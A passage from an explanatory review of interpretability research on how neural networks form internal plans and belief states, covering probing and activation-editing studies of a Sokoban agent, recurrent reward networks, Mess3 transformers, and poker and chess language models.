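- They trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The cheaper standing still was, the more these agents did it, while the total number of steps spent in cycles or standing still stayed roughly constant.

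The third test is the most persuasive, because an easier way to wait should not have replaced the cycles if they were just clumsy wandering. The researchers allow that a small fraction of the cycles may still be accidents.

In a test by Bush and colleagues, the agent needed more thinking time when it had to look further ahead. The player starts each level next to a box, with a target just beyond it. That target lies in the only entrance to a corridor that leads to another box and target. Pushing the first box straight onto its target scores at once but seals the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels with a corridor of length 2 without any extra thinking steps. To do the same, it needed one step for length 6, two for length 10 and three for length 14.

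We would expect this if information about the far box has to travel back along the corridor before it can affect the first move. But that information may not be a plan, because a network that repeatedly applied rules of thumb would also need more passes to connect distant squares. We can only tell whether the network is planning by looking inside it.

### Reading a route from the activations

Bush and colleagues guessed that a Sokoban plan would consist of facts about individual squares, so they probed for the two directions described in the first section, the agent's next approach and the next box push. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. If the agent is about to push a box one square right and then one square down, the box-push value is "right" for the box's current square, "down" for the square to its right, and "never" for squares that no box will leave again.

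For each square, the researchers trained a linear probe on only that square's 32 activations in one layer. Each probe has 160 weights, 32 for each of the five possible values. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. Because most squares have the value "never", they calculated an F1 score for each value and averaged the five scores. The table gives these averages, calculated from the published scores for each value. The ranges cover the three layers.

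| What the probe receives | Agent's next approach | Next box push |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for one square | 80–86 | 87–93 |
| Raw board, one square | 23 | 25 |
| Activations for a 3 by 3 patch | 88–90 | 94–95 |
| Raw board, 3 by 3 patch | 46 | 52 |

The raw-board probe for a single square is given only whether that square holds a wall, a box, a target or the player, so it was bound to score low. Its low score shows only that the network has brought information from elsewhere on the board to the square. Comparing one square with a patch is more informative. A larger patch improves the raw-board probe a great deal but the activation probe only slightly, so most of what the network encodes about a square's future is stored at that square.

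The researchers also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of actions, one for each of the next ten steps. They gave the linear probes for this test a whole layer's activations and 64 times as many weights. These probes did only slightly better than probes given the raw board. This doesn't rule out such a list, since a linear probe could miss it, but the contrast suggests that the agent organises its plan by place rather than by time, specifying which way a box will go from a square without specifying when.

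In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that, on the hardest standard levels, a similar probe for box directions identified at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. They excluded the first five steps of each level, when the plan is still forming.

### Plans that form and change

The three-part test for planning in the first section requires more than an accurate forecast of the agent's behaviour. Bush and colleagues looked for the first two parts, forming and evaluating plans, by watching how the decoded routes change before the agent moves.

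In 1,000 levels, the researchers held the agent still for five steps and applied the probes after each of the 15 passes. The decoded arrows matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly well over the passes, in all three layers. Some parts of the routes grew outwards from boxes and others backwards from targets, with several parts growing during the same pass. They compare this to *bidirectional search*, in which a program searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet.

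The evidence for evaluation comes from individual examples. In one level, the first decoded route pushed a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have sealed the corridor with the player on the wrong side. After a few more passes, the probe decoded a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, the decoded routes at first took two boxes to the same target, and then one of the routes switched to another target.

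When the researchers added a wall across a planned route in the middle of a level, the decoded route changed to go around it in every example they show. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the route changed in some levels but not in others. The network may stop revising a route once it is complete, as Bush and colleagues suggest. The researchers built these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the examples show that such revisions happen but not how often.

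Plans and planning-like behaviour also appeared together in training. Bush and colleagues saved a version of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million. Versions whose plans were easier to decode also gained more from thinking time. Many things improve early in training, so this correlation is only modest evidence that the two are connected. A more specific result is that the versions whose *plans* improved most during extra thinking steps also solved more levels when given those steps.

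### Making the agent take the long way round

To test whether the decoded plan affects what the agent does, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without interference, the agent takes the short one. They then edited the activations in one layer while the agent played. They added the probe's vector for "never" at every square of the short route, and the vector for the direction that leads along the long route at that route's first square. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

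They tried this on 200 levels in which the agent had to choose a route for itself and 200 in which it had to choose a route for a box. Each set consisted of 25 designs in eight orientations. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

| Edited layer | Agent route: probe vectors | Agent route: random vectors | Box route: probe vectors | Box route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
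| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors worked much better than the random ones, but the random ones worked surprisingly often. The random vectors' success on agent routes also varied from one set to another, with a standard deviation of 33 to 38 percentage points. This is probably because the levels offer only two routes, so anything that steers the agent away from the short one tends to count as a success. When the researchers left out the "never" vectors and marked only the start of the long route, success fell much more for agent routes than for box routes. Much of the high score for agent routes therefore comes from keeping the agent off the short route.

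A second experiment is harder to explain that way. The researchers returned to levels with a corridor that a careless push would seal, this time using 200 that the agent could not solve without thinking steps. They edited the agent's plan to mark the corridor's entrance as a square it would later step onto. The agent then moved the box out of the way first and solved levels that it otherwise failed. An edit that merely disrupted the agent would be unlikely to improve its play. The edit also changed what the agent did with a box, even though it concerned only the agent's own route. This would be expected if the network checks the two parts of the plan against each other.

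Intervening in the second layer to mark the agent's route worked well, but marking a better direction for the box there did no better than random vectors. The box intervention did work in the third layer. The network may therefore check for conflicts between routes at or just after the second layer.

Taufeeque and colleagues used a more demanding test in 2024. They edited box directions at ordinary moments in hard levels, where the agent had many options, and checked whether the next action changed as intended. It did in 49.3% of cases. Edits that directed a box into an obvious dead end often failed, so the researchers also tried all three alternative directions for each box. In 82.5% of cases, at least one worked.

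Edits to the agent's own direction did much worse, with 7.1% on average and 20.7% for the best of the alternatives. These figures are far below Bush and colleagues' 90% to 99%, but the tests differed. Bush and colleagues edited several squares at every step in levels with a simple choice, while Taufeeque and colleagues changed a single direction in the middle of a complicated level. Another possible reason, suggested by a later study of the same network, is that the agent's own route matters only while it is not pushing a box.

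### From probes to channels

In the later study, a 2025 paper revised in 2026, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels in the network's three layers and found that they could interpret many of them directly. Their main result therefore doesn't rely on trained probes. One channel, for example, has high values on squares from which a box will move right. They call such channels *path channels*.

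| Type of channel | Number | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Planned movement in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Objects | 8 | Mainly the targets, sometimes boxes or the player |
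| Unlabelled | 21 | No clear pattern |

The first three types make up the 59 path channels. Some of these channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover the period from 10 to 50 steps ahead. The plan is organised by place, so it needs both ranges to store two moves on the same square. For example, if one box will cross a square to the right and another will later cross it downwards, the network keeps the later move in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term one once the first box has gone through.

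To test whether the agent relies on these channels, the researchers wiped a channel's memory of the previous step, leaving only what the network could recompute from a single observation. Wiping all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also wiped 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered it by 41.3%. The plan is the more important part of the memory, though the agent also uses some of the rest.

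Editing the channels directly also worked better than editing along the probes' directions. It succeeded 86.3% of the time for box movement, against 82.5% for the probes, and 53.2% of the time for agent movement, against 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had mixed the channels that matter with others that only correlate with them. This is the problem of correlated variables from the third section, and here the researchers could measure its effect.

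### How the weights build a route

Because a channel stands for a direction, the weights between channels have a readable meaning. A kernel is the small grid of weights that determines how much each neighbouring square contributes to a channel. In the kernels that connect "right" channels to each other, the large weights lie along the horizontal direction, so an arrow pointing right on one square produces another arrow on the next square. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the construction of a plan as follows:

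1. **Starting.** Weights that respond to the picture of the board switch on a few arrows beside boxes and targets.
2. **Extending.** Kernels lengthen these arrows forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Other, weaker kernels add turns, so a route tends to turn only when it cannot continue straight.
3. **Stopping and pruning.** Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels. The extension kernels carry these values back along the route and erase it.
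4. **Choosing.** Short-term channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so the strongest direction remains.
5. **Acting.** The network copies the box's route into the agent's channels, shifted by one square because the player must stand behind the box. The next-action channels then pick out the first move.

A small example shows how this could produce a route. It simplifies the network to whole numbers and a few rules.

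| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | box | floor | floor |
| **2** | floor | wall | wall |
| **3** | floor | floor | target |

Walls also run along the right and bottom edges. The floor is open above and to the left, where the player can get behind the box. The box can reach the target by moving down twice and right twice. Moving it right from a1 leads to a dead end at c1.

Let each square have a value for each direction, where 1 means a box will go that way from there and −1 means that way is blocked. At the start, the box's square has a 1 for both down and right. Square b3 also has a 1 for right, since a push from there puts the box on the target. Each pass extends the 1s by one square along their routes. If a push would move the box into a wall, the square gets a −1 for that direction, and on the next pass the −1 spreads to the square before it.

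| Pass | Right from a1, b1, c1 | Down from a1, a2 | Right from a3, b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1, −1, −1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 4 | −1, −1, −1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

After one pass, the route down from the box meets the route built backwards from the target. A down push from a2 takes the box to a3, where the arrow points right. Meanwhile, the route to the right extends to c1 and fails, and the failure signal spreads back to the box. By the fourth pass, square a1 has a value of 1 for down and −1 for right, so the agent plans to push the box down.

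The good route survives as each square responds to its neighbours, and no step compares two complete routes. The example also shows what Taufeeque and colleagues mean when they say that the kernels encode part of a transition model. To extend an arrow from b1 to c1, the weights must in effect encode that a box pushed right from b1 arrives at c1. The negative values encode a second fact, that a box cannot enter a wall, and the network was not trained to predict either one.

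### Tests of the proposed mechanism

To test whether the account of the weights holds beyond a few chosen examples, Taufeeque and colleagues interfered with individual parts of the mechanism and checked whether the plan failed as the account predicts.

To study pruning, the researchers used a 20 by 20 level in which a route growing back from the target runs into a wall. Normally a negative value appears at the wall, the route shrinks and another replaces it. When they made that value positive, the network kept a route that went straight through the wall. They then collected moments from 512 levels when part of a plan suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers think the intervention worked less often in short-term channels because their negative values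 also help to choose between directions and avoid dead ends.

To test how the agent chooses between plans, researchers built a level with two equally good routes. Normally, one route gains a slight lead and the other disappears. When the researchers removed the weights through which the "down" and "right" channels suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

The account also explains a failure on large boards. The agent learned on small levels, but the researchers could run its recurrent layers on larger ones by replacing the final step that selects an action. It then solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 but failed on those 16 by 16 and larger. The arrows weakened as the route got longer, until they faded out. Multiplying the recurrent weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. The researchers would have had no reason to try this if they had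 known only that a probe could decode the plan. A factor of 1.4 made the plan on a 40 by 40 board chaotic.

Most of this analysis concerns one trained network. The researchers also used an automatic method to label channels in four other networks with the same design but different starting weights. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and kernels that extend routes in both directions. Mutual suppression between directions also appeared, though more clearly in some networks than in others. The automatic method is less reliable than inspection by hand, with an F1 score of 73.7% at finding the known box and agent channels. The replication covers only the networks' structure, and the ablation figures come from the first network alone.

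Parts of the agent's behaviour also remain unexplained. It sometimes saves steps by pushing one box partway, turning to a second and then returning to the first, but the account does not cover how it decides when to switch. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can alter the chosen route for no apparent reason.

### Does the agent search?

The studies disagree about whether the agent's planning counts as "search". Bush and colleagues say that the agent searches in both directions. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that it does not search. They defined search as generating several plans, predicting how each would turn out and picking the one with the highest value, and they found no record of a plan's value in the activations. The number of thinking steps that a level needed also did not correlate with the amount of work that A*, a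 standard search algorithm, needed to solve it.

The later work narrows the disagreement, because it finds that competing routes do coexist for a few passes and that the network selects among them. Taufeeque and colleagues now compare the strength of an arrow to a Q-value, an estimate of how good an action is in a given state. Targets strengthen the arrows that lead to them, obstacles weaken those that run into them, and the network selects the stronger arrow.

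But the strength of an arrow does not measure reward as a Q-value does. The agent loses reward with every step, so a true Q-value would be lower for a longer route. To test whether arrow strength works this way, the researchers gave the network two half-finished routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. In ordinary play, the network chooses short routes because they connect first.

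So the agent has learned a procedure that usually produces short routes without storing their length as a number. The procedure satisfies Bush and colleagues' definition in a modest form, because it generates possible routes and rejects some based on what would happen to a box. It is less clear how the agent rejects routes that fail in subtler ways, such as one that would seal a corridor behind the player, because the pruning that researchers have traced through the weights starts at obstacles.

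Taufeeque and colleagues also call the agent a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The label is fair if the goal is simply to connect boxes to targets. But the evidence does not show that the network represents this goal separately from the mechanism that constructs routes, or that it could use the same mechanism for a different goal.

### Are the probes only reading the agent's habits?

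The probes' labels came from the agent's later moves, so one could argue that the probes detect habits rather than plans. A network that habitually pushes boxes right in a certain kind of passage might mark those squares early without working out what the push would lead to.

The abandoned routes are evidence against this, because a probe that only read what the agent was going to do should not show routes that the agent never takes. Bush and colleagues also removed the player from the board, so there were no future moves to predict, and the probes still decoded routes that joined boxes to targets. In some of these levels the routes later faded away, which the researchers cannot explain. The agent had never seen a board without a player, and only a few examples have been published, so this second result is suggestive rather than decisive.

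The weights are better evidence that the Sokoban agent has more than habits tied to particular patterns. Such habits would need a rule for each pattern, as many of Othello-GPT's neurons seem to have. The Sokoban agent uses the same kernel to extend a route wherever the box is, and can do so across boards much larger than those in training.

The agent's representation is still narrow. A map of arrows implies where a box will go but doesn't depict the future board. It covers the moves the agent is considering and doesn't show what would happen after any given action. It also mixes a forecast of the agent's own behavior with facts about the world, which affects whether we should call it a belief or an intention.

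### How much did the design supply?

Unlike Othello-GPT, which had to learn that E3 lies next to E4, the Sokoban agent did not have to learn which squares are adjacent. Its activations already form a grid that matches the board, and its kernels apply the same weights at every square. Its map of the board, and its ability to apply the same rules across it, therefore come largely from how engineers designed the network.

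The design also makes the transition rule easy to learn. A 3 by 3 kernel has only nine positions, and one of them is "the square to the right". All 32 channels in a layer start out without any meaning, so the network still had to learn to use a particular channel for pushing right and to spread its activation horizontally. But that is a much smaller step than learning the geometry of a board from lists of moves.

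Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in DRC agents with different numbers of layers and passes, in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, and in a Sokoban agent built as a ResNet, a design without recurrent memory. Taufeeque and colleagues also found in 2024 that a ResNet represented a plan that affected its actions. These results show that planning does not require the DRC's particular memory. They do not show whether it requires a grid-like representation, since a ResNet of this kind also processes the board through convolutions. Sokoban is also unusually suited to this way of planning, because the boxes and targets are obvious places to plan forward and backward from. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that it remains an open question whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an environment without such features.

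*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, reports signs that Leela Chess Zero, a network that plays better than any person, computes moves beyond the next one. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as evidence from inside the network for looking a few steps ahead, and Bush and colleagues note that it leaves open whether Leela plans in their wider sense. In Sokoban, researchers have found plans that extend much further ahead and have traced the planning process into the weights. But predicting a route in Sokoban is simpler, because nothing moves unless the agent moves it, while a chess player has to allow for an opponent's replies. The kernels found in the Sokoban agent would not be enough for chess.

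## Networks that track probabilities over what they cannot see

In Othello and Sokoban, the network's input determines the whole state of the game. In many other settings, such as poker, part of the state is hidden, and playing or predicting well depends on estimating how likely each possibility is.

A *belief state* is a probability distribution over the hidden states of the environment, given everything observed so far. The term is technical and makes no claim about belief in the everyday sense. Suppose a treasure is equally likely to lie on the left or the right, and a signal that is right 80% of the time points left. The probability of "left" becomes

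(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

If another independent signal of the same quality also points left, the calculation starts from 0.8:

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94.

The second calculation doesn't use the first signal again, because the 0.8 already accounts for it. A belief state therefore summarises the whole history without storing it.

The hidden state may also change between signals. If the treasure switches sides with probability 0.1 before the second signal, the 0.8 first falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the second signal raises it to only 0.92. The general rule is

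*b*′(*s*′) ∝ *P*(*o* | *s*′) Σₛ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*),

where *b* is the old belief state, *a* the action taken, *o* the new observation and *b*′ the new belief state, scaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. The term *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is a transition model. A network that keeps an accurate belief state must therefore get the same results as a transition model would, at least for the histories it encounters.

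### Estimating a reward that may not come

In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks on tasks that neuroscientists had designed for mice. An odour signals that a reward, a drop of liquid, will probably arrive 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. The reward always comes in Task 1 but is omitted in 10% of trials in Task 2.

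In Task 2, the probability that a reward is still to come is 0.9 just after the odour. If no reward has arrived by the time half of them would have, the probability has fallen to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.1) ≈ 0.82. After 2.8 seconds it is zero.

The networks had 50 units and received only the odour and reward signals, in steps of 200 milliseconds. Their only output was an estimate *V* of future reward, and training reduced the error

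δ = *r* + γ*V*′ − *V*,

where *r* is the reward, *V*′ the estimate at the next step and γ = 0.93 the factor that discounts later rewards. This target is a single number. The belief state has 25, because it also covers how much time has passed since the last event.

Hennig and colleagues trained 12 networks for each task and used linear regression to read the belief state from their units. The regression explained 61% of the variance in Task 1 and 67% in Task 2, compared with 38% and 41% before training. The untrained networks did this well because an odour sets off activity that changes over time, so even random units roughly track the time since the odour. The researchers then adjusted the scale of the random weights so that this activity lasted longer. Once a final weighted sum was fitted, these networks could estimate value nearly as well as the trained ones, and their belief states were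 readable too. Decoding alone is therefore weak evidence here of what training added.

The networks' behaviour over time distinguished them better. Hennig and colleagues gave each network an odour, then no further input, and counted the steps until its activity returned to its resting state. In Task 2 this should happen soon after step 14, when a reward can no longer come. Most Task 2 networks returned at roughly that point, and every Task 1 network took longer than every Task 2 network. The best random networks took about 200 steps after either an odour or a reward. In every trained network, the effect of an odour lasted longer than that of a reward, as it does in the belief states.

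Networks with only two units also learned to estimate value accurately, but their belief states were much harder to read. Larger networks encoded the belief state better without estimating value any better. Estimating value in this task thus doesn't require the full belief state, and some of what the larger networks encode may be a by-product of spare capacity. The researchers did not edit the units to see whether the value estimate changed, so the study tested only whether the belief state was present.

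### Information about the belief state in Q-learners

The networks in the odour tasks only estimate reward and never act. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) studied recurrent agents that choose the action with the highest learned Q-value. In their T-Maze, the agent learns at the start whether a treasure lies up or down at the end of a long corridor, and must remember this until it reaches the junction. In their Mountain Hike, the agent has to reach a mountain top using only noisy readings of its altitude.

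The researchers measured the *mutual information* between the network's memory and the belief state, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. Its unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to tell two equally likely possibilities apart. The measure counts information in any form, including forms a linear probe would miss, so it does not show whether the network could easily use that information. The researchers estimated mutual information with a separate neural network, which gives a lower bound.

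A T-Maze with a corridor of length 50 has 102 states in which play continues, so complete information about the state would be log₂ 102 ≈ 6.7 bits. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits, and no agent with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. With a corridor of length 100, the best agents reached about 7.0 of a possible 7.7 bits.

This is much more than the one bit needed to remember where the treasure is. The rest is useful because Q-learning trains the network to estimate future rewards, which are discounted by a factor of 0.98 for each step of delay. The treasure gives 4 points, so it is worth about 3.3 when it is 10 steps away and 1.5 when it is 50 steps away. To estimate these values, the network also has to track the agent's position.

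In this version of the maze, however, moves always work as intended, and an agent that remembers everything is certain of its state. The high figures therefore show that the agents remember well, but not whether they track degrees of confidence. In a harder version, 30% of moves went in a random direction. The agents with the highest rewards in that version had at least 4.5 bits of information, and the amount again rose during training.

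Across five environments, the correlation between this information and the reward earned ranged from 0.53 to 0.82. Both quantities rise during training, which could produce a correlation even if neither caused the other. The types of network that learned the task poorly also carried less of this information, but that doesn't establish causation either. Lambrechts and colleagues did not intervene on the memory, so this study too tested only whether the information was present.

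They also tested whether agents drop information that doesn't matter. They added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, and gave the agents noisy observations of them. During training, the agents' memory came to hold more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones. In the T-Maze, both trends continued long after the agents had reached their best performance. With four extra variables, though, the agents' memory still held more bits about them than about the maze, because four drifting quantities contain far more information to begin with.

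### Belief states as a shape inside a transformer

When a network learns to predict a sequence, the hidden state can be that of the process generating the symbols. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used *hidden Markov models*, which move at random between hidden states and emit a visible symbol at each step. The main example, Mess3, has three states and the symbols A, B and C. At each step it has a 90% chance of staying in the same state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the other two. It then emits the symbol for the state it is now in 85% of the time, and each of the other two symbols 7.5% of the time.

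An observer who knows these rules starts with a probability of one third for each state. After an A, the probabilities are 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If a B follows, they become about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

The researchers trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol and used linear regression to map its 64 final activations to the three probabilities. The mapped points formed the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle, so the shape did not come from the fitting method.

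Mess3 is nevertheless a weak test of whether a network represents more than its training requires, because the belief state and the next-symbol probabilities determine each other. If the probability of the first state is *p*, the probability that the next symbol is A is about 0.114 + 0.659*p*. A network trained to output the next-symbol probabilities could therefore hardly avoid representing the belief state.

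Another process, RRXOR, avoids this problem. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. Suppose an observer knows that a group of three has just begun and sees its first bit. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first one was. But the first bit affects the third, so a good predictor has to remember it even though it doesn't help predict the second.

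Shai and colleagues found the 36 belief states of the RRXOR process in the transformer, but only when they combined the activations from all the layers. Distances between the states in the network matched distances between the true belief states well (*R*² = 0.95) and distances between next-symbol predictions poorly (*R*² = 0.31). This is better evidence that the network keeps distinctions for later use, as Rofin and colleagues' account of pre-caching would predict. However, combining the layers gives the regression several times as many activations, which makes a good fit easier. Shai and colleagues also cite a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so the task does not require the linear representation that training produced.

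They tested whether the belief states were present but say they did not directly test whether the network uses them for Bayesian updating. A transformer cannot simply apply the update rule one symbol at a time, for the same reason that Othello-GPT cannot replay a long game move by move. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that attention heads carry out a partial version of the update in parallel.

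### Testing whether the belief state is used

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, compared three ways of finding the directions in the Mess3 transformer's activations that encode the belief state: ordinary regression, regression with a penalty on large weights, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which selects directions by their effect on the output. They then moved the activations towards a new belief state and checked whether the predictions changed to match.

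| How the directions were found | Error in reading the belief state | Error in predictions after the edit | Variance of activations along the directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 |
| Regression with a penalty | 0.0040 | 0.002 | 5.1 |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.002 | 9.7 |

The most accurate probe was useless for steering. The weight that a regression gives to an independent direction in the activations is

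*w* = cov / (var + λ/*n*),

where cov is the direction's covariance with the target, var is its own variance, *n* is the number of examples and λ is the size of the penalty. Suppose a direction that the network ignores has a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. Without a penalty its weight is 10, while a direction that carries the real signal, with a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1, gets only 0.5. If λ/*n* is 0.1, the weights become about 0.01 and 0.45. The penalty removes the faint direction and barely changes the important one.

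Emneby and colleagues thus show that a good probe can point in the wrong direction even when the network uses the information. They chose the penalty size by how well the edits worked, so the result shows that suitable directions exist, but not that a penalty will generally find them. They also made the edits just before the output step. Because the Mess3 belief state is equivalent to the next prediction, we can't tell whether an edit there changes a belief state that the network uses or a prediction that it is about to output.

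*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) tests whether transformers use their belief states in a richer setting, where they carry separate belief states about two interacting agents. The researchers replaced one of these with the belief state from another sequence and compared the new predictions with those that Bayes' rule gives for the altered pair. Partial replacements produced intermediate predictions, which would not be expected from a network that had only memorised sequences.

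In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six already trained language models prompts of 20,000 letters generated by hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed for the study. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99 across 40 processes, while probes for shuffled or random belief states failed. For processes other than Mess3, the activations also contained more information about the belief state than the next-letter probabilities could account for. Predictions stayed about as accurate as usual when the researchers patched or steered the activations that encode the belief state, but became much worse when they substituted an unrelated belief state. The researchers had selected processes that the models predicted well, so the results do not show how often language models form these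 representations.

### Hand strength in poker

In poker, the hidden state includes the other players' cards. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with GPT-2's design on more than two million simulated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em. The players bet according to their estimated chance of winning and randomly assigned habits, such as how often to bluff. The researchers hid some symbols in each record and scored the network only on filling them in.

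A linear probe identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair, two pair or three of a kind, with about 80% accuracy, and a nonlinear probe did so with about 98%. A nonlinear probe also estimated the player's *equity*, or chance of winning, with the other players' cards masked. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with values from simulations, so they explained about a third of the variance.

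The researchers tested the probes on new hands, limited the number of examples of common ranks so a probe could not succeed by always guessing them, and repeated the training with different random seeds. They report no comparison with the raw input or an untrained network. This is a serious gap because the nonlinear probe could have worked out much of the answer itself. The rank of a hand follows from cards that appear in the record, and the probe did best on the first layers.

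Equity is closer to a belief state, since it depends on what the other players might hold. But it is one number, and two very different distributions over the opponents' cards can give the same chance of winning. Kamel and colleagues prove that the probability of any future event is a weighted sum of the belief state's probabilities, as long as the players' strategies are fixed. So if the network stored the belief state linearly, a linear probe should have been able to read equity, yet the reported result comes from a nonlinear probe. Their appendix describes editing the activations as part of the research programme but gives no results. The study is evidence that the network carries some information about hand strength, but it does not show that the network tracks what the opponents may hold, or that it uses any of this information to predict their actions.

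### Board and player skill in chess transcripts

A chess transcript determines the board position but not the strength of the players, which a reader can only estimate from their moves. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers to predict the next character in 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest setting of Stockfish, rated roughly 1300.

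The table shows how well linear probes could read both the contents of each square and whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050.

| Network with 16 layers | Contents of a square | Player's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| Untrained | 74.7% | 69.3% |

Some clues to skill must be easy to find in the text, given the result for the untrained network, but training still helped a good deal. Predicting the exact rating was harder. The average error was 150 points, against 215 for the untrained network, partly because most players in the data had similar ratings.

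Karvonen tested whether the network uses both variables. To edit its representation of the board, he found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece on that square. He then checked whether the network's moves were legal on a board without the piece. The edit raised the share of legal moves from 40.5% to 92.0%. The share was low without the edit because the network kept choosing moves for the deleted piece.

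An edit that only stopped the network from moving that piece would also have raised this figure. Comparison with the original board gives more specific evidence. Only 85.4% of the same moves were legal there, so at least 6.6% must have been legal only with the piece gone, for example because another piece moved onto its square. The edits also had side effects, such as making the positions of other pawns less distinct in the probe's readings. In the smaller network, editing only the fifth of eight layers gave 85.5% legal moves, while editing only the last gave 42.5%, little better than no edit. Hazineh and colleagues had found the same advantage for middle layers in Othello.

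To edit the network's skill, Karvonen computed the difference between its average activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak ones. He added this vector to the network's activations or subtracted it from them while the network played 5,000 games against Stockfish. The table gives the network's scores, counting a draw as half a win.

| Start of the game and network | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
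|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 16 layers | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Normal, 8 layers | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| After 20 random moves, 16 layers | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| After 20 random moves, 8 layers | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The drop in the last column is weak evidence, since almost any disturbance would make the network play worse, though the network still made legal moves more than 98% of the time. Damage does not easily explain the gain after random openings. Random moves resemble those of a very weak player, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The network seems to have continued these games as a weak player would, and adding the vector restored much of its ability.

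These experiments show that an estimate of skill affects the network's moves, but not that the estimate is a full belief state. For that, the network would also have to represent how uncertain the estimate is and update it after each move roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Karvonen did not compare the network's estimate with one calculated by Bayes' rule.

### What reward and prediction training keep

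Training for reward favours only distinctions that affect future rewards. A network can treat two hidden states alike if the same actions lead to the same rewards from both. This explains why two units were enough in the odour task and why Q-learners gradually lost information about the drifting variables. A large network can still keep some irrelevant information, as Ravichander and colleagues found in language networks.

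Training a network to predict favours tracking anything that will affect a later symbol, whether or not it matters for winning. If Lambrechts and colleagues had trained their networks to predict the next observation, ignoring the drifting variables would have made the predictions less accurate, because those variables appear in the observations. Karvonen's network kept an estimate of skill that made it play worse after a random opening, because weak moves were the better prediction. Training it to win would not have rewarded imitating those moves.

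This contrast relies on comparing different networks on different tasks, since none of these studies trained the same network in the same environment for both reward and prediction. Hennig and colleagues leave open whether predicting the next observation would have given results like theirs. The evidence is also uneven, because researchers have tested whether prediction-trained networks use their information about hidden states, but both studies of reward-trained networks tested only whether that information is present.

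The difference would matter most if the goal changed. Hennig and colleagues point out that a full belief state is enough for any task in the same environment, such as finding water when thirsty and food when hungry. A network that kept only the information needed for one reward might have to learn to track the rest from scratch.

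## Tests of whether the learned model is coherent and complete

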